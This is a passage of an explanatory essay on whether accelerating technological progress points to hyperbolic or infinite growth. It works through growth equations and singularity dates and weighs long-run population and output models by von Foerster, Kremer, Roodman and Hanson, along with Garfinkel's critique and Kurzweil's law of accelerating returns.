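# Can Accelerating Technological Progress Be Extrapolated to Hyperbolic or Infinite Growth?

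## What do accelerating returns and hyperbolic growth mean?

Populations, economies and technologies grow by feedback. People have children who have children, firms reinvest their profits, and engineers use today's tools to make better ones. The standard model of this process is exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

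Hardly anyone expects a real population or economy to become infinite. The curves get attention because some fit long stretches of the past, and because a new feedback loop may be forming in which AI systems help design their successors. People who study that loop call its extreme form an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, examine this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

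### Returns, growth rates and acceleration

Talk of "accelerating returns" tends to run together three quantities that can move in different directions.

The return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. Macmillan's *6.2 Production in the Short Run*, a microeconomics text, gives the usual example of a firm that hires more workers without buying more equipment. Output rises, but each new worker adds less than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. Returns are distinct from the growth rate of output, which is a percentage per year. Growth accelerates when that percentage rises. An economy that grows by 2 per cent every year adds a larger amount each year because the total is bigger, but its growth rate is constant. An economy that grows by 2 per cent, then 3, then 4 is accelerating.

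When each input has diminishing returns, the growth rate can still rise or fall. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* points out that the law of diminishing returns concerns one input that varies alone, so output can still rise greatly when all inputs increase together. In an economy where output equals machinery to the power 0.75 times knowledge to the power 0.75, doubling either input alone raises output by 68 per cent, which is a diminishing return, but doubling both raises it by 183 per cent. If the economy puts a fixed share of its output into each input, each round of investment adds a larger percentage to the existing inputs than the last, and the growth rate climbs. If the powers were 0.4 instead, doubling both inputs would raise output by only 74 per cent, each round of investment would add a smaller percentage than the last, and growth would slow. Both economies have diminishing returns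 to each input, but growth accelerates in the first and slows in the second because the powers sum to 1.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, works through a similar case in whole numbers. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment raises every input to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, like adding a second copy of the economy, and doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output has grown first by a factor of 4 and then by a factor of 9. If technology stays at 1, output instead goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth. Technology makes the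 difference because everyone can use an idea at once, whereas only one person at a time can use a drill. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds that output can accelerate like this even while the returns to investment in technology are falling.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who held that nature's part in production tends to diminishing returns and man's part to increasing returns. Sandberg also describes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", in which each stage of technology supplies the methods for the next. This law covers both ordinary exponential growth and growth whose rate keeps rising. A more useful, narrower definition is that returns accelerate when progress raises the rate of further progress more than proportionally.

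### One equation and its solutions

A single equation holds all these cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the growing quantity, whether people, output or technology, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant k scales that gain. The growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback, since doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays at k if p equals 1, and rises without limit if p is above 1.

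To find A at any date, put everything that involves A on one side and time on the other:

A^(−p) dA = k dt

Then add up both sides from the start, where A equals A0, to time t. For any p other than 1, the result is

A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

The left-hand side therefore moves along a straight line as time passes, and the slope of that line decides everything.

When p is below 1, A grows without limit as a power of time, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0, A gains a constant amount each year, and at p = ½ it grows roughly as the square of time.

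The formula fails at p = 1 because 1−p is zero. The sum on the left is then a logarithm, and the solution is the exponential A = A0e^(kt), which doubles every 0.69/k years.

With p above 1, the exponent 1−p is negative, so A^(1−p) is a reciprocal, 1 divided by A^(p−1), and the line slopes downward. It begins at A0^(1−p) and loses k(p−1) in every unit of time. Dividing the starting height by the rate of loss gives the moment at which it touches zero:

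t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

A reciprocal can reach zero only if the quantity underneath is infinite, so t* is the singularity date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets there by adding up waiting times. Each small gain in A takes a time proportional to 1/A^p, and when p is above 1 these times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to have a finite sum. (The link between rising growth rates and infinity belongs to this particular equation; Ord shows that other equations give curves that outrun every exponential and never blow up.)

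If A starts out growing at a rate g, it reaches infinity at time t* = 1/(g(p−1)). A quantity that starts at 3 per cent a year gets there in 33 years if p is 2, in 67 years if p is 1.5, and in 333 years if p is 1.1. If p is 1.01, it takes more than three thousand years, and for most of that time no one could tell the curve from the exponential at p = 1, which never reaches infinity in finite time.

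A p above 1 doesn't have to be assumed directly. It can emerge from two ordinary processes that reinforce each other, as in a model by the historian Andrey Korotayev that Sandberg describes. In this model, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, and population grows until it reaches the number that current technology can support. If technology were constant, population would level off, and if population were constant, technology would grow exponentially. When both change and population stays close to its limit, population becomes proportional to the level of technology. Technology's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its own level, so p = 2.

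### The same growth counted in doublings

The equation has a simpler reading. Under dA/dt = kA^p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Call that ratio q, and call the length of the first doubling D. The time for all the doublings together is

S = D + Dq + Dq² + Dq³ + ...

Multiplying every term by q gives the same series without its first term, so qS = S − D, and S = D/(1−q). The sum is finite only if q is below 1, that is, if p is above 1. The following calculations assume that the first doubling takes two years.

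| p | Ratio q | Successive doublings (years) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | no finite total |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no finite total |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 2, 1.87, 1.74, 1.62 | about 30 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |

In the bottom row, the tenth doubling ends about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, for a total increase of a thousandfold. If every doubling took two years, the increase by then would be fourfold.

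Ord uses that bottom row to retell Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model. Suppose that computers take over the work of making computers faster. Every doubling of their speed also doubles the speed of the designers, so if the first doubling took two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. The model assumes, without saying so, that every doubling needs the same amount of design work. If each needs one and a half times as much work as the last, while the designers still become twice as fast, q is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and infinitely many doublings take eight years in total instead of four. If each needs twice as much work, q is 1 and growth is only exponential. If each needs three times as much, progress slows down even as the machines get faster. Growth theorists model both effects, faster research and harder problems, with an idea production function, an equation for the pace of technological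 progress.

The original was less tidy than the retelling. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved every four years or so. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. He then wrote two equations. In the first, the total community of computer scientists, c, grows at a rate equal to spending on AI, R, times the computing power that a dollar buys. In the second, that computing power improves at a percentage rate proportional to c. With c set to 1 at the start, the two combine into

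dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

where a is 0.1733, the value that matches a four-year doubling. Once c is large, the squared term swamps the others and the equation behaves like the case p = 2, so Ord's series has the right exponent.

Solomonoff defined R so that at R = 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole community of human computer scientists. He calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years, or after 11.11 years with a tenth of the spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Less spending delays the singularity in this model but does not prevent it. He did not take the infinity literally, and wrote that such results usually show that the equations stop being valid near the infinite point. The assumption that worried him most was that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential pace, since that had so far depended on a succession of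 new technologies from the vacuum tube to the integrated circuit. He thought a hundredfold expansion in about 11 years was very likely.

### Why the curves look alike at first

Growth in a limited environment usually follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. The standard version, the logistic curve, comes from adding a brake to the exponential equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

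K is the ceiling on A. When A is 1 per cent of K, the proportional growth rate is still 99 per cent of k, and the slowdown is almost impossible to detect. At half of K, that rate has fallen by half, and the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. Sandberg applies the idea to knowledge by supposing that the universe holds a finite number of useful facts, so discovery gets harder as fewer remain.

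The table below compares an S-curve with a ceiling of 10, an exponential, and a hyperbola with p = 2. All three start at 1 and initially grow by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.78 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 7.57 | 20.1 | none |

After five years the highest and lowest values differ by less than 2 per cent, which is within the error of most economic statistics. The S-curve and the exponential are still only 6 per cent apart in year 30, although only the S-curve will level off. Over a short enough stretch, any smooth curve is close to a straight line with the same starting slope, and these three differ in how that slope changes later.

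On ordinary axes, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the exponential, the hyperbola and the S-curve all bend upward at first and are hard to compare by eye. A logarithmic vertical axis makes them somewhat easier to tell apart. On this axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. The exponential becomes a straight line, the hyperbola still bends upward, and the S-curve starts almost straight and then flattens.

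A hyperbola can also be replotted as a straight line. For p = 2, plotting 1/A instead of A gives a line that falls steadily to zero at the singularity date, a property that *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) uses to define hyperbolic growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) uses the growth time, 1 divided by the growth rate, which stays constant under exponential growth and falls in a straight line to zero under hyperbolic growth. Roodman keeps the logarithmic vertical axis and spaces the years by the logarithm of the time left before 2047, the median date at which his fitted model reaches infinity. This also makes a hyperbola straight, but the analyst must choose the end date before drawing the horizontal axis, so a straight line there shows that a hyperbola fits the past but is not independent evidence for the date.

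An S-curve can also begin as a hyperbola. Ord illustrates this by taking an equation for faster-than-exponential growth and subtracting a braking term that starts near zero and eventually dominates. Growth would follow the hyperbola closely at first and level off later, at a height not evident from the early data. Early data can therefore fit a hyperbola well even if growth has a finite ceiling.

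### What is in dispute

Steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. Ord notes that economists call this a knife-edge case, because any departure from 1, however small, eventually leads to a different kind of growth. Roodman argues that the standard theory gets steady growth only by assuming that some input, usually technology or labour, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. When he lets every input respond to output, his models typically explode or decay. But output per person in the industrial countries has grown at a fairly even pace for more than a century, and Roodman himself finds that the world economy has grown more slowly since 1990 than his model predicts.

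The disagreement is over whether p has ever been above 1 for the economy or for technology as a whole, whether machines that do research could raise it above 1, and how long it could stay there before a limit took hold. That duration is better measured in doublings than in years. In Solomonoff's series, as Ord describes it, the first doubling takes two years and the next nine together take slightly less. If a limit stopped the process a week before the end of the fourth year, seven doublings would already have happened, a more than hundredfold increase.

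## Does the long history of population and output point to infinite growth?

The first evidence for a growth exponent above 1 came from population estimates. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in *Science*. *Doomsday* fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and extended the curve until it reached infinity, on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks the choice of a Friday the 13th shows they were joking about the date.

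The curve rests on a serious argument about how people affect each other. As Roodman's technical paper explains, exponential growth needs no contact between people. If two separate populations each grow by 1 per cent a year, so does their total. But people compete for land, which slows growth as numbers rise, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. Von Foerster and his colleagues therefore let the growth rate depend on population size. Their equation is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the population, and they found a p close to 2.

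### The forecast and the actual population

In early October 2026, about five weeks before the forecast date, the world has a little over 8 billion people. The table below compares past population with a hyperbola of von Foerster's type, with p = 2, that passes through the 1960 population and reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The population estimates come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

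| Year | Hyperbola (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 170 |
| 1000 | 197 | 265 |
| 1500 | 383 | 425 |
| 1650 | 536 | 545 |
| 1800 | 890 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,591 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,475 | 5,333 |

The curve is far too low for the ancient world, but it lies within about 5 per cent of every estimate in Kremer's series from 1650 to 1990. For thirty years after the hyperbola was published, total population alone gave little reason to abandon it.

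The growth rate turned down much sooner. On a hyperbola with p = 2, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left. That was 1.7 per cent in 1968, when actual growth was still above the curve and peaked at 2.1 per cent, according to Roodman. Kremer's figures give growth of 1.8 per cent a year in the 1980s, compared with about 2.4 on the curve. By 2020 actual growth had fallen to about 1 per cent, while the curve's rate had risen to 15. Total population responded late because it reflects all past growth, so a few decades of slower growth barely changed it at first. The gap then widened fast, as the hyperbola rose from 29 billion people at the start of 2020 to about 2 trillion now.

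### Why more people could mean faster growth

Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. His model is close to Korotayev's, in which technology and population raise each other, but it starts from production. Output Y depends on technology A, the number of people N and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A N^α

The exponent α is below 1, so labour has diminishing returns and output per person, A N^(α−1), falls as N rises. Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles at the number of people whom current technology can support at the subsistence income, y*:

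N = (A/y*)^(1/(1−α))

The quantity 1−α is land's share of output, and Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate. With that share, the exponent in the formula is 3, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. The extra people absorb the whole gain, so income per person does not rise.

Those people then produce ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however large the population is. An invention also costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a million. A population twice as large therefore improves technology twice as fast in percentage terms:

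(dA/dt)/A = gN

Here g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so p = 2, as in Korotayev's model.

One obvious doubt is whether inventions keep raising technology by the same percentage as it advances. Kremer tries a more general equation that he takes from the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = gNA^φ, in which φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further invention. His simple model has φ = 1. If φ is 0, each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology, which is an ever smaller percentage of the total. Working through the same steps gives

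p = 2 − (1−α)(1−φ)

With land's share at one-third and φ at 0, p is 1.67. If capital also enters production and land's share is only a tenth, p is 1.9. Growth stays hyperbolic in both cases, because the growing number of inventors more than makes up for the shrinking percentage each one adds to technology.

Another doubt is that populous countries have not always been inventive. Kremer answers that his model applies to everyone who can share ideas, even if ideas spread slowly. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it had the skills and institutions to use technologies from all over the world. He also accepts that poverty may hold back research, which would explain why poor, crowded countries produce little of it. This doesn't change the long-run prediction, because in his model better technology raises population while income per person stays the same.

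### Kremer's test

In the first of two tests of the model, Kremer compared the growth rate of world population with its size over a million years. In his data, the population grew by about 0.005 per cent a year in 10,000 BC, when it was 4 million, by 0.25 per cent in 1500, when it was 425 million, and by 2 per cent in 1960, when it was 3 billion. Roodman reports that Kremer's regressions give a p of 2.03, or 2.22 when the data stop in 1960.

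The relation between population and its growth rate is loose over shorter spans. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 200 BC and did not grow that fast again until after AD 1000. Population had increased fivefold by then, so on the simple model its growth rate should have been about five times as high. The series also shows population flat or falling during the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the wars of the early seventeenth century. A trend can hold on average despite such shocks, but two thousand years without acceleration is a long exception in a history of only twelve thousand years of farming.

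Kremer's other test compares societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population, as he predicted. This evidence bears more directly on the mechanism, because accelerating growth in the world data could have many causes. But there are only a handful of such societies, and the larger ones may have had other advantages, such as better land.

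### How falling birth rates cut the loop

Kremer's loop requires higher output to lead to a larger population. That link weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. He also cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation, in which better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each.

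Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model. If population takes time to respond to better technology, income per person rises in the meantime. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, this slow rise in income eventually lowers population growth. The same model can therefore produce population growth that accelerates for thousands of years and then peaks.

Technology's growth after the peak depends on φ, but there is no singularity if φ is 1 or below. If φ is 1 and population levels off, technology grows exponentially at the rate gN. If φ is below 1, Kremer shows that technology's growth rate settles at n/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of population. If φ is 0, for example, population growth of 1 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 1 per cent a year. At that value, if population stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero.

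The blogger Scott Alexander drew the same conclusion in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He argued that growth was hyperbolic until about 1960, then stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra inventors. On this view, growth could accelerate again if output could be turned into researchers by some means other than childbirth, and some people now expect AI to do this.

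Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at an average of about 1.7 per cent a year. This doesn't refute Kremer, because the country could draw on ideas from elsewhere, but it shows that population growth can slow for a very long time without a visible slowdown in the growth of living standards.

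### Roodman's single accelerating curve

Growth in world output has slowed less than growth in world population, because people have become richer as well as more numerous. Roodman also considers output a better measure than population of a society's capacity to innovate, so he fitted his main model to gross world product (GWP). His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each producing $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

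In words, his equation is

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^(p−1) + δ + random shocks

The constant s reflects how much of its output a society reinvests and how productive that investment is, and δ allows for depreciation. Roodman writes B for p−1, so B is above 0 when p is above 1. The shocks are his main addition to earlier work. When growth depends on earlier growth, a plague that delays one invention also delays everything that would have followed from it, whereas ordinary curve-fitting treats each deviation from the curve as independent of the others. In twenty simulated histories, all starting from the real value for 10,000 BCE, one economy reached infinity by 3000 BCE and others had still not done so by 5000 CE.

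He estimates B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which makes p about 1.55. This is well below von Foerster's and Kremer's value of 2 but still well above 1, the threshold for hyperbolic growth. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Starting from 2019, half the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. If the equation is right, the chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, but this figure doesn't measure how likely the economy is to keep following the equation.

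Roodman refitted the model to other versions of the data:

| Data | p | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE to 2019 (his preferred fit) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with the oldest values cut by almost two-thirds | 1.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with the oldest values nearly tripled | 1.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE to 2019 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, with yearly data after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
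| From 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| From 10,000 BCE to 2000, using the economist Brad De Long's estimates | 1.52 | 2022 |

Changing the ancient values hardly affects the projected date of the singularity, but changing the end of the series affects it far more. With data up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moved it to 2047. In both cases the singularity lay about thirty years after the last observation. The median date from the fit based on De Long's estimates has already passed without a singularity.

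The date moves later because output has fallen behind the curve. A smooth curve with p = 1.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 grows by about 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019. GWP doubled over those years, growing by only 3.7 per cent a year. For 2026 the curve implies growth of about 9 per cent.

Roodman's test exposes this problem. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and then checked where the new value fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, these positions would be spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came out above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

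The same equation does worse on other series. For population, the median singularity date is 2175. For GWP per person, p is 2.7, and the typical simulated path explodes by 6600 BCE. Roodman had warned that the equation suits income per person less well, because people do not reinvest an average in itself. Even so, the equation, with its constants fixed, fits the growth of total output much better than it fits the rise in living standards, which now drives a large part of that growth.

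### When explosion turns into collapse

Roodman also simulated an economy that makes output from technology, capital, people, skills and natural resources. Resources start out plentiful and renew themselves by 0.1 per cent a year, as sunlight replenishes the biosphere, but production depletes them. For a long time the economy is too small to do much damage, so resources slowly increase, and the economy takes off about a thousand years earlier than it would with a fixed stock. The take-off then consumes resources faster than they can recover, and output falls to zero almost at once.

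The people in the simulation don't conserve a resource as it runs short or look for substitutes, so the total collapse is no more a forecast than the infinity was. The simulation does show that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years and then fall, with no sign of the fall in the earlier output data. Roodman concludes that the human economy may be less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests.

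### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a series of exponential phases rather than a hyperbola. In his account, the economy grows exponentially for a long time, then a faster-growing kind of activity appears within it. This activity is at first too small to affect the total, but it eventually makes up most of the economy, and the economy's growth rate then rises to match.

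Hanson worked from De Long's estimates of world output, with different figures for the period before farming. He combined successive exponentials, x and y, with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how sharply one gives way to the other. If a is 1, the formula simply adds them. If a is very large, the total jumps to whichever is bigger. If a is close to 0, the changeover is very gradual. His preferred fit, in the version of May 2000, has three modes:

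| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth in world output | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 580-fold | about 140 times |

The hunting mode's speed-up is measured against the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Farming replaced hunting abruptly (*a* = 2.4), which Hanson thinks makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry came in gradually (*a* = 0.094), and he suggests that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farm tools.

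The average error of this fit is 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours the modes, because three exponentials with two changeovers have eight adjustable numbers, compared with at most three for a simple hyperbola. The modes should therefore fit better even if the underlying process were smooth.

Hanson then asks what a fourth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, such a mode has a barely noticeable effect on growth in 2041, but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

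The close agreement among those three figures depends on Hanson's choice of formula. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which did almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. This fit adds a mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and gives the next mode a doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

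The timing of the next mode is even harder to predict. If it arrived after industry had multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did, it would have come in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. Hanson checked the method by fitting both versions to data that stopped in 1900. The plain sum implied that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred fit implied only 22-fold, mainly because it dated the arrival of industry forty years too late. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

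Growth since then has also been slower than his preferred fit implied. The fit had the economy moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years by about 2020, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

A series of growth modes can also lead to infinite growth if new modes keep coming. Suppose that each mode lasts for nine doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before. The industrial mode would then last 57 years, the next less than five months and the one after that less than a day. All the modes after the industrial one would together last less than five months. Roodman points out that such a series ends in a singularity even though each mode is exponential. Hanson does not expect a singularity, because he thinks growth would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

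### How reliable are the ancient numbers?

Both descriptions depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population atlas supplies most of the estimates between 10,000 BC and 1900. Roodman quotes them as saying that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a What We Owe the Future review of the available datasets, describes the method behind one of the longer datasets as educated guesswork.

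Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 per cent. Roodman warns that this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because scholars have copied and adjusted each other's figures. One database gives its margins of error as 5 per cent for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. Roodman used these margins to give the oldest values about a third of the weight of modern ones.

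Population estimates for earlier periods are even less reliable. Hanson rejected one set of prehistoric estimates as forty-year-old speculation and used a newer estimate of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman checked the calculation behind that estimate and found that multiplying the stated area by the stated population density gives nearly 10 million people.

The income estimates also involve guesswork. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 in 10,000 BCE and uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. Between these dates, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became better off.

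### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the data cannot support the claim that growth was hyperbolic before modern times. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he ran a regression on population data up to 1700, the result was consistent with any p from about 0.8 to 1.5, a range that includes exponential growth but excludes Kremer's value of 2. Garfinkel put little weight on this result, because bad data cannot provide good evidence for or against hyperbolic growth.

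The early acceleration depends on uncertain population estimates. In Kremer's table, population grows by an average of 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.06 per cent from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, which is within the database's margin of error, growth was slower in the later period than in the earlier one. In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted this point, though he disagreed with much of the essay.

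Garfinkel also questioned Kremer's model. He found that it may no longer give hyperbolic growth if one of its main parameters is estimated from recent data. Roodman cites an estimate from American research between 1930 and 2015 that corresponds to a φ of −2.1, meaning that each advance makes the next much harder. With that value, the formula gives a p of 0.97, just below the threshold, if land's share is one-third, and 1.69 if it is a tenth. Whether the model implies hyperbolic growth in ancient times therefore depends on land's share and on whether an estimate from modern research applies to Neolithic farmers.

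He also doubts that invention drove most growth before modern times. Farmers increased output in other ways too, by clearing land, raising more draught animals and adopting crops from elsewhere. These processes can support more people without the proportional link between population and ideas that Kremer's model relies on.

Garfinkel's alternative is that growth sped up in separate episodes. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies relied on plants and muscles for energy. Most people in farming societies were poor and uneducated, and organised research played almost no part in their economies. Industrial societies differ on all of these points, so their faster growth may have come from a single transition. He cites as an example the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which expanding trade raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving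 machines worthwhile, and the machines led to sustained innovation.

Christiano thinks a smooth but noisy acceleration is the simpler hypothesis. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, so it should have to fit much better to be preferred. It also fits badly after 1500, the only period for which Garfinkel trusts the data. Christiano adds that long lists of differences between farming and industrial societies weaken the case for a sudden break, because its proponents must then explain why so many things changed together.

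Garfinkel replied that the centuries after 1500 are a poor test, because the one-time arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas raised populations in the Old World. He also thought that the changes could have triggered one another, as they do in Allen's account. He judged the two stories about equally plausible. He therefore claimed only that history gives weaker grounds for expecting an explosion than people had assumed, not that the hyperbola is false.

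### Does p have to be 2?

Roodman found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, as his own test had also suggested. But he objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, which is Kremer's case of p = 2. A singularity only requires B to exceed 0, so Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 still leads to infinity even though it is far from 1.

The range for p in Garfinkel's regression rules out 2, but most of it lies above 1. The top of the range, 1.5, is not far from Roodman's estimate and would mean hyperbolic growth, while 0.8 would mean growth slower than exponential. Population data up to 1700 therefore cannot settle whether growth was heading toward a singularity.

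Roodman also complained that few people in this debate say what would count as a bad fit. Any curve fits any history if every gap between them counts as noise. Data can contradict a model only if the model specifies what kind of noise to expect. Roodman's does, and the long run of low values since 1990 counts against it.

### What each description implies for growth

If Roodman's curve still holds, growth should already be much faster than it is and should rise every decade. Random shocks can explain a slow spell, but each slow decade makes that explanation less likely and pushes back the projected date of infinite output. Roodman reads the curve as a sign of direction and instability. In his view, output could soar, most plausibly through AI, or it could collapse.

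On Hanson's account, slow growth today is weak evidence about the next growth mode, because a new activity can grow very fast while it is still too small to affect the total. In his illustration, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its value one year and by 6 per cent the next, which would take a growth rate of 3 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. Early signs would appear in small parts of the economy that double much faster than the rest. However, most such activities slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy, and only two or three in the whole history he covers did not.

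If the industrial revolution was a one-off transition, as Garfinkel thinks possible, past growth gives no particular reason to expect another. Growth could stay steady or fade as populations stop growing, and any case for explosive growth would have to rest on a specific new mechanism.

Christiano draws a weaker lesson that doesn't depend on choosing between a curve and a series of episodes. He suggests that the wait for the next big acceleration has tended to be a small multiple of the economy's doubling time at that point. Output now doubles about every two decades, so another acceleration this century would be a serious possibility. He also thinks several decades of slowing growth should raise the odds of stagnation, and he sums up the historical evidence for a coming take-off as "maybe, maybe not".

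## Has technology itself shown accelerating or diminishing returns?

Population and output measure technology only through its effects. Some writers have tried to measure the pace of invention directly, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Kurzweil argues that technology speeds up its own progress. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb find that each new advance takes more research than the last. Both use improvements in computers as a leading example.

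### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described a feedback loop in which engineers use each stage of technology to build the next, as chip designers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. That alone would make progress exponential. He added that as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on using and improving it, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He called this double-exponential growth and thought it applied to every evolutionary process, including biological evolution.

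Progress in any single method follows an S-curve, slowing as the method nears its limits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that a new method takes over when progress in the old one slows, so overall progress continues. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

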